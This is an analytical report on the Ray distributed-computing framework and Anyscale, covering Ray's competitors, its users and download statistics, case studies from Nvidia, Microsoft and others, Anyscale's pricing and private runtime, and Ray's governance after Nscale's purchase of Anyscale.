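Each of Ray's main competitors handles some of this work at least as well. Spark is still a strong choice for joining and summarising large tables, and many companies already keep their data in systems built around it. It is less suited to pipelines that mix CPUs and GPUs. Databricks' *Distributed LLM batch inference* gives instructions for using Ray Data with vLLM, even though Spark's creators founded the company. The service is in beta, but it suggests that Databricks considers Ray useful alongside Spark for this kind of job.

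Dask is closer to Ray in style, since it also runs Python functions on many machines. Its tables and arrays closely resemble those in pandas and NumPy, two libraries that most data scientists know, so it may require fewer changes for an analyst whose table no longer fits on one computer. Dask offers less than Ray for training large models or serving them to users, which much of Ray's recent development has focused on.

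Many laboratories train models with Slurm, a free scheduler from scientific computing. A researcher asks for 64 nodes for three days, and Slurm starts the job when that many are available. PyTorch's own launcher, torchrun, then starts a copy of the training program for each GPU and restarts the copies after a failure. This works well for the main training run of a language model, in which every GPU does much the same thing for weeks. For such a run, Ray would add another layer to maintain and might bring little benefit.

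Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into this arrangement because the GPUs do different jobs and have to exchange answers and weights. A laboratory can use Ray without giving up Slurm, by having Slurm reserve the machines and Ray divide the work among them. Microsoft's AI group runs Ray on both Slurm and Kubernetes.

PyTorch Monarch is probably Ray's most direct challenger. Meta's PyTorch developers introduced it in October 2025, the same month Ray joined the PyTorch Foundation. Like Ray, Monarch lets one Python program control actors on many machines. Its developers designed it around large groups of GPU processes that receive the same instruction, which suits training and reinforcement learning. Monarch is much newer than Ray and lacks Ray's range of libraries for data and serving.

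*LlamaRL* is evidence that reinforcement learning can work at a very large scale without Ray. Its system is built only on PyTorch and follows a similar design, with a single program in control. It trained a model with 405 billion weights up to 10.7 times as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat. DeepSpeed-Chat doesn't use Ray either, so the result doesn't show that PyTorch alone is faster than a good Ray framework.

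### Kubernetes beside Ray

Ray usually runs on top of Kubernetes, although the two are often described as competitors. Kubernetes runs containers, which package a program with everything it needs. It assigns each container to a machine, replaces containers that fail and can request more machines from a cloud provider. Ray runs inside those containers and divides a program's work among them. With software called KubeRay, an operator can describe a Ray cluster in a file and have Kubernetes create it.

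When a machine fails, Kubernetes can start a replacement container. It doesn't track the lost tasks, some of which last only milliseconds, but Ray can rerun them. Ray doesn't set up the machines or share them among a company's other programs. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* (2025), Chris Aniszczyk of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes, calls the two "naturally complementary".

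Ray and Kubernetes compete to some extent in serving language models. A company can put vLLM into containers and have Kubernetes run several copies, without Ray. Anyscale argues that Ray Serve is easier for complicated deployments, because developers write them in Python and Ray places the GPU workers automatically. With Kubernetes alone, developers write configuration files and add separate tools for tasks such as sending a user back to the same replica. Anyscale wants customers to choose Ray, though, and engineers who already know Kubernetes well might find the configuration files easier. Free projects such as llm-d and Nvidia's Dynamo now supply many of the parts that Kubernetes lacks.

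### When Ray is unnecessary

A model that fits on one machine usually doesn't need Ray. At two bytes per weight, a language model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which is too much for one 80-gigabyte GPU but fits easily on a node with eight. vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* recommends splitting such a model among the GPUs of a single node. By default, vLLM does this with Python's ordinary tools for running several processes.

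A model with 405 billion weights needs 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 that those eight GPUs have together, so it has to span at least two nodes. vLLM uses Ray by default in this case, but Ray is still optional, because an operator can start vLLM on each node by hand and give both the address of the first. That is simple enough for two nodes, but an operator with fifty copies of the model, changing traffic and frequent failures would need another way to start, place and replace them all.

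Ray is also a poor choice for a job that a single computer finishes overnight, unless someone needs the result sooner. A developer would have to set up and secure a cluster to save a few hours. If the data grows later, the developer can usually move the program to Ray without rewriting its functions, so there is little to gain from adopting Ray early.

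## Who uses Ray, and how good the evidence is

Companies can install Ray without telling Anyscale, so nobody has a full list of Ray's users. There is good evidence that some very large AI projects depend on it. The total number of users and the number who pay Anyscale are much less certain.

### Free users and paying customers

Nscale named only three Anyscale customers in the July 2026 announcement of the sale. It wrote that Anyscale powers AI at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange; Bedrock Robotics, which is developing self-driving construction machines; and Runway, which makes models that generate video.

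In October 2025 Nishihara and colleagues listed companies whose uses of Ray featured at that year's Ray Summit, including xAI, Netflix, ByteDance, Apple, JPMorgan and BMW. These companies use Ray, but they may run the free version and have no contract with Anyscale. Zhitao Li, a director of engineering at Uber, an early user, gave slightly more detail in the Linux Foundation's announcement that Ray was joining the PyTorch Foundation. Li called Ray "a core part of our AI platform" and mentioned training, tuning and data processing. Li is in a position to know, but a supporting quote in a press release is bound to be favorable, and this one contains no figures.

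According to Philip Wang's account of Ray Summit 2026, some of the companies that spoke there use Anyscale. Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, runs its training on it, and part of the drug-discovery company Recursion uses it for a service that predicts a protein's structure and how tightly a candidate drug will bind to it. Among the other speakers, Spotify runs Ray on Google's Kubernetes service, Capital One uses the free KubeRay software, and Microsoft's AI group has its own fleet of GPUs. These three may still buy something from Anyscale, but the account doesn't suggest that they need to.

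Discord, the chat service, first used free Ray to train recommendation models, and its advertising and safety teams later adopted it too. According to Blockchain.News' *Ray Day NYC Spotlights AI Scaling from Coinbase, Discord, Torc*, managing several Ray clusters on Kubernetes became a bottleneck, and Discord switched to Anyscale's paid product. Anyscale would like every large user of free Ray to make the same switch, but it has competitors. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod enhances support for Ray* (2026) lists similar problems, such as jobs that hang and GPUs that sit idle because each team has a fixed share, and presents Amazon's managed service as the solution.

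### What the download counts measure

In October 2025 the Linux Foundation gave Ray's totals as 237 million downloads and more than 39,000 stars on GitHub, where a star is a bookmark that any user of the site can add to a project. Older and newer figures are available from sites that track software packages:

| Date | Downloads in total | Downloads in the past month | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|
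| Around mid-2024 | – | 4.2 million | 31,467 |
| October 2025 | 237 million | – | over 39,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 805 million | 15.3 million | about 43,000 |

The 2024 figures come from Ecosyste.ms and the 2026 downloads from Pepy. The latest star count is less certain because it comes from *ray-project/ray* on beam, a little-known site.

The total more than tripled in a year, but downloads recently fell by about 60%. Pepy counted about 94.6 million in the three months to early October 2026. Only 15.3 million of those came in the last 30 days, down from an average of nearly 40 million in each of the previous two months. Most of Ray's users probably didn't give it up in September, just after more than 2,000 people had attended its conference. A handful of automated systems could cause such a drop by starting to reuse a saved copy of Ray instead of downloading it every time.

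Any claim about growth therefore depends heavily on which months are compared. Nishihara and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that downloads had grown nearly tenfold in a year, but they grew less than fourfold in the more than two years from mid-2024 to the latest month. Stars rose by about a quarter between mid-2024 and October 2025, which suggests that interest among individual developers grew far more slowly than downloads.

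PyPI records a download each time a computer fetches Ray. Many companies test every code change in fresh containers, and each container may install Ray again. If a team of ten developers made 50 changes a day and tested each one in 20 containers that install Ray, it would generate 1,000 downloads a day, or 30,000 a month. About 500 such teams, or 5,000 people, could account for all of Ray's downloads in the latest month. According to PyPI Stats' *FAQs*, there is no easy way to separate these automated downloads from the rest. People may also download Ray without ever using it when they install one of the 310 packages that Ecosyste.ms listed as depending on it.

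Download counts can also understate use. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains that pip, the usual installer, can reuse a saved copy, and that some organisations keep internal mirrors of the whole repository. A bank with a thousand Ray developers could therefore show up as a single download. The guide calls the counts "highly inaccurate", which is one reason PyPI doesn't display them.

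Ray's 805 million downloads must overcount its users far more than they undercount them. Nscale's press release refers to "tens of thousands of developers" in Ray's community, and Nscale had a strong incentive to choose a generous number. The Linux Foundation's *PARK Stack* page lists 8,965 contributors to Ray, compared with 39,781 for PyTorch. Most users of free software never contribute to it, so tens of thousands of users is believable and hundreds of thousands is possible. The download count does little to narrow that range.

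### GLM, Nemotron, Composer and MAI

Anyscale wrote in July that Ray is used to build "many frontier model families, including GLM, Nemotron, Composer, and MAI". The developers' own technical reports confirm that Ray was used for the first three, but its role was narrower than "build" might suggest.

GLM is a family of language models from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes slime, the framework Zhipu wrote for reinforcement learning. Ray lets slime run the inference and training engines on the same GPUs or on different ones. Zhipu's engineers found that sharing GPUs worked better for mathematics and short coding problems. For long software engineering tasks, they separated the engines so that AI agents could keep working while the model trained. Zhipu used slime again for its next major model, according to *GLM-5* (2026). The Instella team used Miles, a framework that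 grew out of slime, for reinforcement learning, according to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). Miles also uses Ray to coordinate machines. The team used a different framework for all earlier training.

The evidence for Nemotron, Nvidia's family of free models, is even stronger. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NeMo RL, Nvidia's reinforcement learning library, uses Ray to manage the machines it runs on. Nvidia gives NeMo RL away, which also spreads Ray. *Motif 3* (2026) describes another model developed with both. But for the models in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia ran reinforcement learning on 576 GPUs with an older tool, NeMo-Aligner, so Anyscale's statement may not apply to every Nemotron model.

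Composer is a coding model from Cursor, which sells a program for writing software with AI. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes a training system built on Ray and PyTorch. The model attempts coding tasks, and Ray's object store holds the attempts until the training workers are ready for them, moving some to disk if memory runs short. If a machine fails, a spare takes over and training continues.

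But training was only one of four separate services. Cursor ran the coding tasks on Anyrun, its internal platform for "running untrusted code at scale". Anyrun gives every attempt its own virtual machine, and each of its clusters can start more than 500 a second. Cursor's engineers don't explain why they didn't use Ray for this, but it was probably because Ray does little to protect programs on a cluster from one another. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the inference. Cursor also started from an existing model, Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights. Ray was therefore important in making Composer 2, but many of the hardest pieces came from elsewhere.

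MAI is the model family from Microsoft's AI group. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model from scratch, and *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* emphasises that the group relied on in-house infrastructure, including its own reinforcement learning framework. That is compatible with Anyscale's statement, because an in-house framework can run on Ray, as Cursor's does. At Ray Summit 2026, three Microsoft engineers described using Ray for data generation, pretraining and reinforcement learning. This would be a broader use of Ray than the other three developers describe, because it includes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from its main body of text. But the public account of the talk comes from Anyscale and doesn't connect Ray to any particular MAI model.

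Anyscale's list contains no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Albergotti's 2024 article on Anyscale's new chief executive called Anyscale a "software provider for OpenAI" in its headline. This supports a connection at the time, but is not evidence about the models OpenAI trains now. xAI's appearance at Ray Summit 2025 shows that it used Ray, but not that it trained its Grok models with Ray.

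### Nvidia's slow starts

Nvidia's engineers have published an account of using Ray for the reinforcement learning of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion weights. It is one of the most useful accounts of Ray in practice because it describes what went wrong. The reinforcement learning ran on more than 3,000 GPUs. Some workers trained the model, others generated answers, and others ran the test environments or judged the results. Slurm allocated the machines, and Ray ran the workers on them.

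At first, starting a job took more than half an hour. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) traces the delay to two queues. Nvidia's launch script sent Slurm several commands per node, hundreds in total, and Slurm handled them one at a time. Ray's single-threaded control service then had to register a huge number of actors at once. It could not keep up, so start-up took between 25 and 49 minutes and sometimes failed. Each half-hour start left 3,000 GPUs idle, wasting 1,500 GPU-hours.

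Nvidia's engineers replaced the many Slurm commands with a single one for the whole cluster. They also turned short-lived actors into tasks and made the workers on each node share the actors needed for start-up, which eliminated 40% of the registrations. Anyscale fixed the remaining problem in Ray 2.55. The engineers attribute that problem to an earlier change that had made Ray slower. Start-up time fell to about ten minutes, but the engineers don't separate the effect of Anyscale's fix from that of their own changes, so it is unclear how much other users would gain just by updating. The fix is included in the free version of Ray.

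Ray identifies nodes by random numbers unrelated to their position in the data centre, so GPUs that constantly exchanged data could end up in different racks, with a slower connection between them. Nvidia wrote a script that reads each GPU's rack from the hardware and passes it to Ray, then sorted the workers so that each closely connected group stayed in one rack. This made the whole job 20% faster. The 13% gain that Nvidia reported at Ray Summit was for a newer generation of hardware. Tying each worker to the processor nearest its GPU added another 10% to the job's speed.

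Ray seems to have caused few failures once a job was running. Inference engines accounted for 56% of the software failures, the sandboxes and tools that the model used for 36%, and everything else for 8%. Some of the inference failures could have started in Ray, however.

### Microsoft's 32,000 workers

Microsoft's engineers met a similar limit in a different part of Ray. Their programs controlled the cluster through a proxy that passes messages to Ray's control service. Creating the actors took 42.6 seconds with 8,000 workers and 89.4 seconds with 32,000. Routine messages slowed down even more. With 8,000 workers, 99% arrived within 18.3 seconds, but with 32,000 that took 55.3 seconds.

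The team wrote a replacement called RELAY, which sends messages in batches and spreads delivery across a tree of intermediate processes. With RELAY, creating actors took 32.7 to 34.5 seconds at every size tested, and 99% of routine messages arrived within about 3.6 seconds. Philip Wang reports a 2.85-fold speedup in actor creation at 32,000 workers, but the reported times imply about 2.6 or 2.7.

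Microsoft and Nvidia both kept using Ray when it became slow, which is a point in its favour. But both had engineers who could diagnose a fault deep inside Ray and work around it. Users with that much expertise have the least need for a paid service, so Ray's most impressive users may be unlikely customers for Anyscale.

### Torc, Capital One and Spotify

Three other talks at Ray Summit 2026 described more ordinary work. Anyscale chose the speakers and wrote the summaries, and it was unlikely to include a team that had tried Ray and abandoned it, so the talks are best read as examples of what Ray can do when a project goes well. Developers do sometimes manage without Ray. *LlamaRL*, for example, describes a system that uses only PyTorch.

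Torc replaced five separate training systems with a single Ray cluster on Anyscale. Preparing driving data takes a lot of CPU work, and Ray let the company add CPU machines without also adding GPUs. The share of time its GPUs were busy rose from 30–40% to about 90%, and each pass through the training data became 3 to 3.4 times as fast, on cheaper machines. These figures fit together well, since GPUs that are busy 90% of the time do between 2.25 and 3 times as much work as before. According to Blockchain.News, Torc said at an earlier event that a pass had gone from 20 minutes to 5 without extra hardware. Part of the gain probably came from merging the five systems, which Torc might have been able to do with other software.

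Capital One was training a model on sequences of financial events, using more than 500 million records totaling 3.5 terabytes. Loading the data was so slow that one pass through it took 32 hours. The bank's engineers used Ray Data to feed 64 GPU workers and Ray Tune to run 200 experiments at once. Their search for the best settings, which had taken three to five days, then took about four hours.

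The published 16-fold speedup doesn't match those figures, which imply a gain of 18 to 30 times. Running 200 experiments at once also takes a lot of hardware, and the summary gives neither the cost nor the new time for a single pass. Capital One gets its answers sooner, but it is unknown whether it also spends less.

Spotify's machine learning platform, Hendrix, uses Ray to prepare data and to train and evaluate models. Over a year, the number of teams on the platform grew 2.5 times and its GPU use grew 30 times, to more than a million GPU-hours a month, the equivalent of nearly 1,400 GPUs running day and night. The teams need different and sometimes incompatible software, so Spotify's engineers let each group of Ray workers have its own container, with a small Ray process running beside it. The growth is better evidence of Spotify's demand for AI than of Ray's quality, but the company was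 evidently willing to keep building on Ray.

Nishihara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Ray "drives billions of dollars of annual compute consumption". At $3 per GPU-hour, a plausible rental price, Spotify's usage would cost about $36 million a year, so 28 users of that size would spend $1 billion. A cluster of 3,000 GPUs like Nvidia's would cost $79 million if it ran all year. The claim is believable because Ray's users also include Microsoft, ByteDance and other very large companies. However, nearly all of that money goes to GPU suppliers, and Anyscale earns something only when a user also pays for its software.

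## What Anyscale sells on top of free software

A team that uses free Ray still has to rent machines, install the same packages on all of them, block unauthorized access, replace machines that fail and shut the whole cluster down afterwards. The Anyscale Platform does most of this for a fee. It also runs programs on the Anyscale Runtime, a proprietary version of Ray that Anyscale markets as faster and more reliable than the free one.

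### Workspaces, dashboards and queues

Developers usually start in a workspace, an online programming environment with a Ray cluster behind it. Anyscale advertises that a workspace starts in less than a minute. A developer writes and tests a program there, then submits it as a job, which runs once and stops, or as a service, which keeps answering requests. Anyscale adds machines when the load rises, removes them when it falls, and can update a service without taking it offline. An administrator can save a working setup as a template for new colleagues. Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Ray Summit 2025*, present these templates as a replacement for long wiki pages of manual steps that often break.

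Other tools help developers find faults. Anyscale's dashboards show the stages of a Ray Data or Ray Train job and remain available after the cluster has shut down. Anyscale can keep the logs of training jobs for 30 days, so developers can read error messages without leaving expensive machines running. Another tool records which datasets and models each job used, which helps when an auditor asks what went into a model. Anyscale calls this lineage tracking, but it is separate from the lineage that Ray uses to recreate lost results.

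The platform's scheduler is meant for companies that have more work than their fixed number of reserved GPUs can handle. In an example from Wang and Zhu, an experiment runs on reserved Nvidia H200 GPUs until a more important job needs them. The scheduler then moves the experiment to other rented machines and brings it back when the important job needs fewer GPUs. The platform can also search several regions and cloud providers for available GPUs, although moving the data to them takes time. Both features were still in beta in November 2025.

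### One job from request to shutdown

Anyscale divides its service into a control plane and a data plane. The control plane is Anyscale's system for handling requests, permissions and monitoring. The data plane is the machines that run the customer's programs, usually in the customer's own cloud account.

Suppose a developer wants to caption photographs on Amazon's or Google's cloud. According to Anyscale's *Architecture*, the developer's laptop sends the control plane a request that specifies the cloud account, the types and number of machines, and the packages the program needs. The control plane checks the developer's identity and permissions. It then orders the machines from the cloud provider using a role the customer has granted it, and stores no permanent passwords. Once the machines are running, they report to the control plane and download the packages.

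The developer's program then goes directly to the cluster, and the photographs don't have to pass through Anyscale's systems. The cluster sends regular health reports to the control plane. If Ray needs more machines, it sends a request to the control plane, which orders them. The cluster therefore needs fewer permissions in the customer's account, which limits what an intruder could do with a hijacked cluster. If the job fails, Anyscale restarts it. When the job ends, the control plane has the cloud provider remove the machines.

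Some information does leave the customer's account. Anyscale's 2024 documentation lists Ray's system logs, memory and processor use, job start and stop times, and the packages each program needs. Logs written by the customer's own code stay with the customer. Anyscale therefore learns a fair amount about how a customer works without needing to see the photographs.

In the Azure version, a small program in the customer's cluster regularly checks Anyscale's control plane for instructions and carries them out, as Microsoft explains. The control plane never contacts the cluster directly, so the customer can block all incoming connections from Anyscale.

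### Who pays for the machines

A customer can use machines that Anyscale provides or bring its own. Customers who use Anyscale's machines get one monthly bill from the company. A customer with its own cloud account pays the cloud provider for the machines and Anyscale for the software, and can use GPUs it has already reserved. It also gets round-the-clock support, whereas customers who use Anyscale's machines are limited to five support cases, which Anyscale answers only in business hours.

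Anyscale charges in credits that cost one dollar each. It lists hourly rates of $4.96 for a machine with an A100 GPU, $9.29 with an H100 and $10.68 with an H200. These rates appear to cover the machine as well as the software, because renting an A100 alone costs $3 to $4 an hour. The list has no separate rate for customers who bring their own machines.

The 200-minute captioning job from the Ray Data example can be used to estimate a rough bill. Suppose the job uses ten A100 machines with one GPU each, and that adding four machines with 32 virtual CPUs each doubles its speed. In November 2025, Anyscale charged $2.08 an hour for a CPU machine of that size.

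| Cluster | Time | GPU machines | CPU machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GPU machines | 200 minutes | $165.30 | – | $165.30 |
| 10 GPU machines and 4 CPU machines | 100 minutes | $82.65 | $13.86 | $96.51 |

The extra machines reduce the bill by 42%, but if the customer forgets to switch the cluster off, ten idle A100 machines add $595 in twelve hours, about six times the price of the job. Anyscale can shut down idle clusters automatically, but customers still have to watch their spending. One reviewer quoted in AWS Marketplace's *Anyscale Platform, Powered by Ray* wrote in September 2026 that idle or oversized clusters "can get expensive quickly".

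Larger customers can negotiate discounts by committing to spend a certain amount. On Amazon's marketplace, Anyscale sells non-refundable one-month contracts in blocks of $1,000 and charges separately for any use beyond the contract. Two of the three options put $1,000 of each month's purchase towards email support, which Anyscale provides from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. Pacific time on business days. A customer who bought five blocks under either option would have $4,000 left for computing.

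### The private runtime

Anyscale (2024) introduced its private version of Ray as RayTurbo in October 2024 and now calls it the Anyscale Runtime. It accepts the same commands as free Ray, so customers can move existing programs to it without rewriting them.

Part of the appeal of Anyscale's private runtime is that it loses less work when something fails. *Announcing Anyscale Runtime for Faster, Cheaper and More Resilient AI* (Liaw and Wang, 2025) describes a training run on ten high-end GPUs that crashes after 19 hours and wastes "tens of thousands of dollars". At Anyscale's rate for the H200, the most expensive GPU on its list, those 19 hours would cost about $2,000. Free Ray Train can already restart from the last saved version of the model, so a developer who saves regularly would lose only part of that amount. The private runtime can also continue from the exact piece of data where training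 stopped, so the developer doesn't have to work out which examples the model has already seen.

Anyscale's larger claims concern speed and cost. It ran these tests itself, comparing the runtime with free Ray:

| Test | Free Ray | Anyscale Runtime | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an image model on about 10 terabytes of data | 772 seconds | 431 seconds | 1.8 times as fast |
| Cost of the image job on a fixed cluster | $170 | $63 | 63% less |
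| Cost of the image job on a cluster that changes size | $142 | $23 | 84% less |
| Summarising a large table with 128 CPUs | about 913 seconds | 99 seconds | 9.2 times as fast |
| Serving recommendations with four copies of a model | 900 requests a second | 6,300 requests a second | 7 times as many |

Anyscale has published the code and data for these tests, so others can repeat them. The runtime probably beats free Ray on these jobs, but the size of the gain is less certain. If both image runs had used the same machines, the faster one should have cost about $95, but Liaw and Wang report $63, so the machines or the billing must also have differed. They also don't state whether the $63 includes Anyscale's fee, which could change the comparison a lot.

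The table test used the first query of TPC-H, a standard set of database tests. That query summarises one large table without combining it with others, so it is an easy case for a system that has to move data between machines. Elsewhere in the announcement, Wang and Zhu report a 2.5-fold gain for structured data on "select TPC-H queries". A customer who often combines tables should expect a gain closer to that lower figure.

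The sevenfold gain in serving may be out of date. It came partly from a more direct path between users and the model, which free Ray Serve lacked when Anyscale ran the test in 2025. The free version gained a similar path in the June 2026 redesign.

Other tests showed gains of at least tenfold in preparing data for models, on datasets from one gigabyte to one terabyte, and about 40% in processing video for quick replies. Anyscale also claims that reinforcement learning is eight times "more scalable", but Liaw and Wang don't describe the test behind that figure. The improvement relates to InfiniteAPPO, an RLlib algorithm that is still in beta. Customers have to ask Anyscale's support staff for help to start using it. The gain would do little for teams that use verl or OpenRLHF instead of RLlib.

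Anyscale's customer stories are harder to interpret. Geotab, which analyses how people drive, processed 43 times as much video and used its GPUs four times as well. Better use of the same GPUs would explain only a fourfold gain, so the rest probably came from changes to the program or extra hardware. Tripadvisor cut the cost of one type of data processing by 70%, but Anyscale doesn't say what system Tripadvisor used before.

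An older Anyscale page, *RayTurbo*, advertised a sixfold saving over paid services from Amazon and OpenAI for processing text with language models. That figure doesn't measure how much a company already using free Ray would save.

User reviews provide a little outside evidence. The platform averaged 4.4 out of five stars across 28 ratings on AWS Marketplace in autumn 2026. A reviewer in banking credited its optimisations with keeping costs under control, while another complained that the price rose with use. A third praised it for hosting front-end web projects, an unusual use for a service built around GPU clusters. None of these reviewers compared its speed with that of free Ray. A company considering the runtime would learn more by running one of its own jobs on both versions. Anyscale gives new customers $100 in credit, which buys about 20 hours on an A100 machine.

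### The Azure version

Anyscale has sold its platform through the marketplace of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, since September 2025. In November 2025 it began a private preview of a version built into Azure, and it expected to release the finished product in 2026. This version entered public preview on 2 June 2026, and Microsoft's *Anyscale on Azure pricing* still described it as a preview on 22 November.

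The main attraction of buying Anyscale through Azure is administrative. Staff sign in with their existing Microsoft accounts, and the customer's usual Azure rules apply to Anyscale too. Microsoft sends the customer one invoice, with separate charges for Anyscale's software and the machines. Many large companies have promised to spend a certain amount on Azure, and Anyscale's charges count towards that amount. A team that wants to try Anyscale may therefore not need a new contract or budget.

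Stanley, Hu and Gupta (2026) wrote in *Anyscale on Azure Enters Public Preview* that the preview brought "the full Anyscale Platform" to Azure, but Microsoft's documentation from the same month listed services, job queues, the scheduler for reserved GPUs, lineage tracking and budgets as unsupported. The preview also had no uptime guarantee and was available only in some regions. A company could use it to train a model or process data, but not to run a chatbot as a managed service.

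Two early users, the self-driving car company Wayve and the satellite-imagery company Xoople, have large amounts of their own data to process, so the preview suits them well. Anyscale also reports that customers cut total costs by up to 90%, but it is again comparing against a mix of other data tools and paid model services, so the figure doesn't show what they would save compared with free Ray on Azure.

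### Anyscale Endpoints

Anyscale has also sold direct access to language models through Anyscale Endpoints, a pay-per-use service that it still listed in July 2024. Customers sent requests to models that Anyscale ran on machines from Amazon and Lambda Labs, a smaller cloud company. They couldn't choose which company's machines were used, and Anyscale listed security certifications for Amazon but none for Lambda Labs.

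Endpoints doesn't appear on Anyscale's current price list, which includes only charges for machines. With Endpoints, Anyscale had to provide the GPUs and risked getting too few requests to pay for them. The platform mostly avoids this risk because customers with their own cloud accounts pay for their own idle GPUs. Anyscale now argues against the pay-per-use approach for large amounts of company data. Stanley and colleagues write that such data is too large to process cheaply through model services that charge by the token.

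### Competing with a free version

A company can avoid Anyscale's fee by running Ray itself, as Capital One does with KubeRay, but its engineers then have to secure the clusters, store the logs and decide who gets the GPUs. Whether this saves money depends largely on the size of the company. If Anyscale charged 10% on top of the cost of the machines, a company that spends $100,000 a year on GPUs would pay $10,000, far less than one engineer's salary. Spotify, whose GPU use would cost about $36 million a year at typical rental prices, would pay $3.6 million, enough for a dozen engineers at $300,000 each.

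A faster runtime could change that calculation. Halving Spotify's GPU time would save $18 million, five times the assumed fee. Companies of this size may run Ray themselves because they expect a much smaller gain on their own work, or because they want full control of their systems. Some also write their own improvements. Philip Wang reports that Periodic Labs, which is building an AI scientist, combines Ray with its own software for reinforcement learning and serving models. Periodic Labs says its system trains 4.5 times as fast as the free alternatives it tested.

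The large cloud providers are both Anyscale's partners and its competitors. Monroy and Melkote (2025), in *Simplifying AI Development at scale*, announced that Google would integrate RayTurbo with its Kubernetes service. But Google's customers can also run free Ray there, and engineers from Google and Anyscale have added support for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. AWS (2024) promoted Anyscale's runtime to users of its Kubernetes service. Amazon's SageMaker HyperPod supports Ray without that runtime, but can also run Anyscale's platform. Microsoft tells Azure users they can choose free Ray, Anyscale's service or a combination. These companies earn money from the machines whichever version a customer picks, so they have less need than Anyscale to charge for Ray itself.

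Databricks also offers Ray alongside Spark, which is convenient for companies that already keep their data there. Another alternative, Domino, offers Ray with one click, along with Spark and Dask.

Anyscale's paid software also competes with its own engineers' work on free Ray. In November 2025 the company advertised the ability to resume interrupted data-processing jobs as a reason to buy the private runtime. Free Ray Data has since gained checkpointing, and the fix for Nvidia's slow starts went into the free version too. These improvements keep developers interested in Ray and bring in potential customers, but they leave Anyscale with less to sell. If it kept the best improvements private, outside companies would have less reason to contribute their own.

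Anyscale charges mainly for running Ray well, and promises that customers can leave. Some companies evidently find this worth paying for, since Anyscale reported in July 2026 that its revenue had grown by more than 70% in a single quarter, though it didn't disclose the revenue figure. The promise mostly holds for programs, because the private runtime and free Ray accept the same commands. But a customer that left would have to replace the workspaces, dashboards, permissions and scheduling rules its staff relied on, and any program that used InfiniteAPPO would need a different algorithm.

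## Who controls Ray after the sale, and what Nscale gains

A company that stops paying Anyscale can keep running its programs on free Ray, because Anyscale doesn't own Ray. Nscale won't own it either. It is buying a company that employs some of the people who know Ray best, which will give it a lot of influence over Ray's future but little power to keep Ray from anyone else. After the purchase closes, control would be divided like this:

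| Part of the business | Who would control it |
|---|---|
| The Anyscale Platform, the private runtime and the Anyscale name | Nscale |
| Contracts with customers | Nscale, within the terms Anyscale agreed |
| The work of about 200 employees | Nscale, as long as they stay |
| Ray's existing code | Nobody; anyone may use, change and sell it |
| The name "Ray" | LF Projects, a legal entity of the Linux Foundation |
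| Decisions about Ray's future code | A committee of six that includes three founders of Anyscale |

BTW Media, a technology news site, makes much the same distinction and treats the staff as the part that needs the most care. Neither company has disclosed any arrangement to keep the staff from leaving.

### The Apache licence

Ray's developers publish its code under the Apache License 2.0, an open-source licence. Anyone may use the code, change it and sell the result without paying or asking permission. A company that passes on a copy has to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files it has changed. It doesn't have to publish its changes, so Anyscale can keep its own runtime private, as could any other company, including Amazon.

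Nobody can withdraw this permission from code that is already public. Contributors keep the copyright in what they write, according to Ray's *Governance*, so Nscale will presumably acquire the copyright in whatever Anyscale's employees have added to Ray. But Anyscale has already licensed that code to everyone permanently. The licence also covers any Anyscale patents that the company's contributions rely on, so Nscale couldn't use those patents to charge people for running the code.

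The owner of an open-source project can sometimes publish new releases on stricter terms, but Ray's charter requires the Apache licence. Ray's three lead maintainers, who have the final say on difficult decisions, can approve exceptions, but only for another open licence. To change the rule, they would need the support of most of the committee and the approval of LF Projects. Nscale therefore can't move Ray to a closed licence without the Linux Foundation's agreement, which it is very unlikely to get. It could still put its best new work into the private runtime, as Anyscale already does.

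### The foundation and the name

When Anyscale handed Ray to the PyTorch Foundation in October 2025, the founders said they wanted to build a worldwide community of contributors. In his GitHub post *Ray joining PyTorch Foundation*, Nishihara promised a technical charter but said he didn't expect day-to-day development to change. The transfer gave the foundation control of Ray's legal framework, but much the same people continued to develop it.

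LF Projects almost certainly owns the US trademark on "Ray" now. Anyscale applied for the trademark in September 2019, and the trademark office registered it in January 2023. GleanMark's *RAY Trademark* now lists LF Projects as the owner. TrademarkDir's *RAY Trademark* still shows Anyscale at the top of its entry but includes LF Projects further down, as an out-of-date record of a transferred trademark would. Ray's governance rules also refer users to LF Projects for its trademark policy.

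Even with the code free to all, a company that owned the name could try to restrict its use, for example by stopping Google from advertising a "Ray" service. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Communities and Trademarks* (2020) calls neutral control of a project's trademarks a "key prerequisite" for open governance and warns of an imbalance when one company in the community owns them. Nscale will have to follow the same trademark policy as Google. Anyscale's private runtime already has a name without "Ray" in it.

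### Six people and three deciding votes

A technical steering committee, not the Linux Foundation, decides which features Ray gets. Ray's *People* page listed six members in June 2026: Edward Oakes, Richard Liaw, Stephanie Wang, Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica. The last three, all founders of Anyscale, are also the lead maintainers. Below the committee, nearly 70 committers check proposed changes, and nobody can add code to Ray until one of them approves it.

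The committee tries to reach consensus. Some decisions need more than 67% of its members, and since four out of six is 66.7%, that means five votes:

| Decision | Votes needed with six members |
|---|---|
| Settle a dispute the committee can't resolve | 2 of the 3 lead maintainers |
| Add or remove a committee member | 5 of 6, and 2 of the 3 lead maintainers |
| Remove a lead maintainer | 5 of 6 |
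| Add a committer | 5 of 6 |
| Remove a committer | 4 of 6 |
| Change the charter | 5 of 6, 2 of the 3 lead maintainers, and LF Projects |

Any two of Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica can therefore settle a deadlock, even if the other four members disagree. Any two of the three can also block a new member or prevent the removal of a lead maintainer. This leaves a lot of power with the people who started Anyscale, although the project's supporters describe it as community governed.

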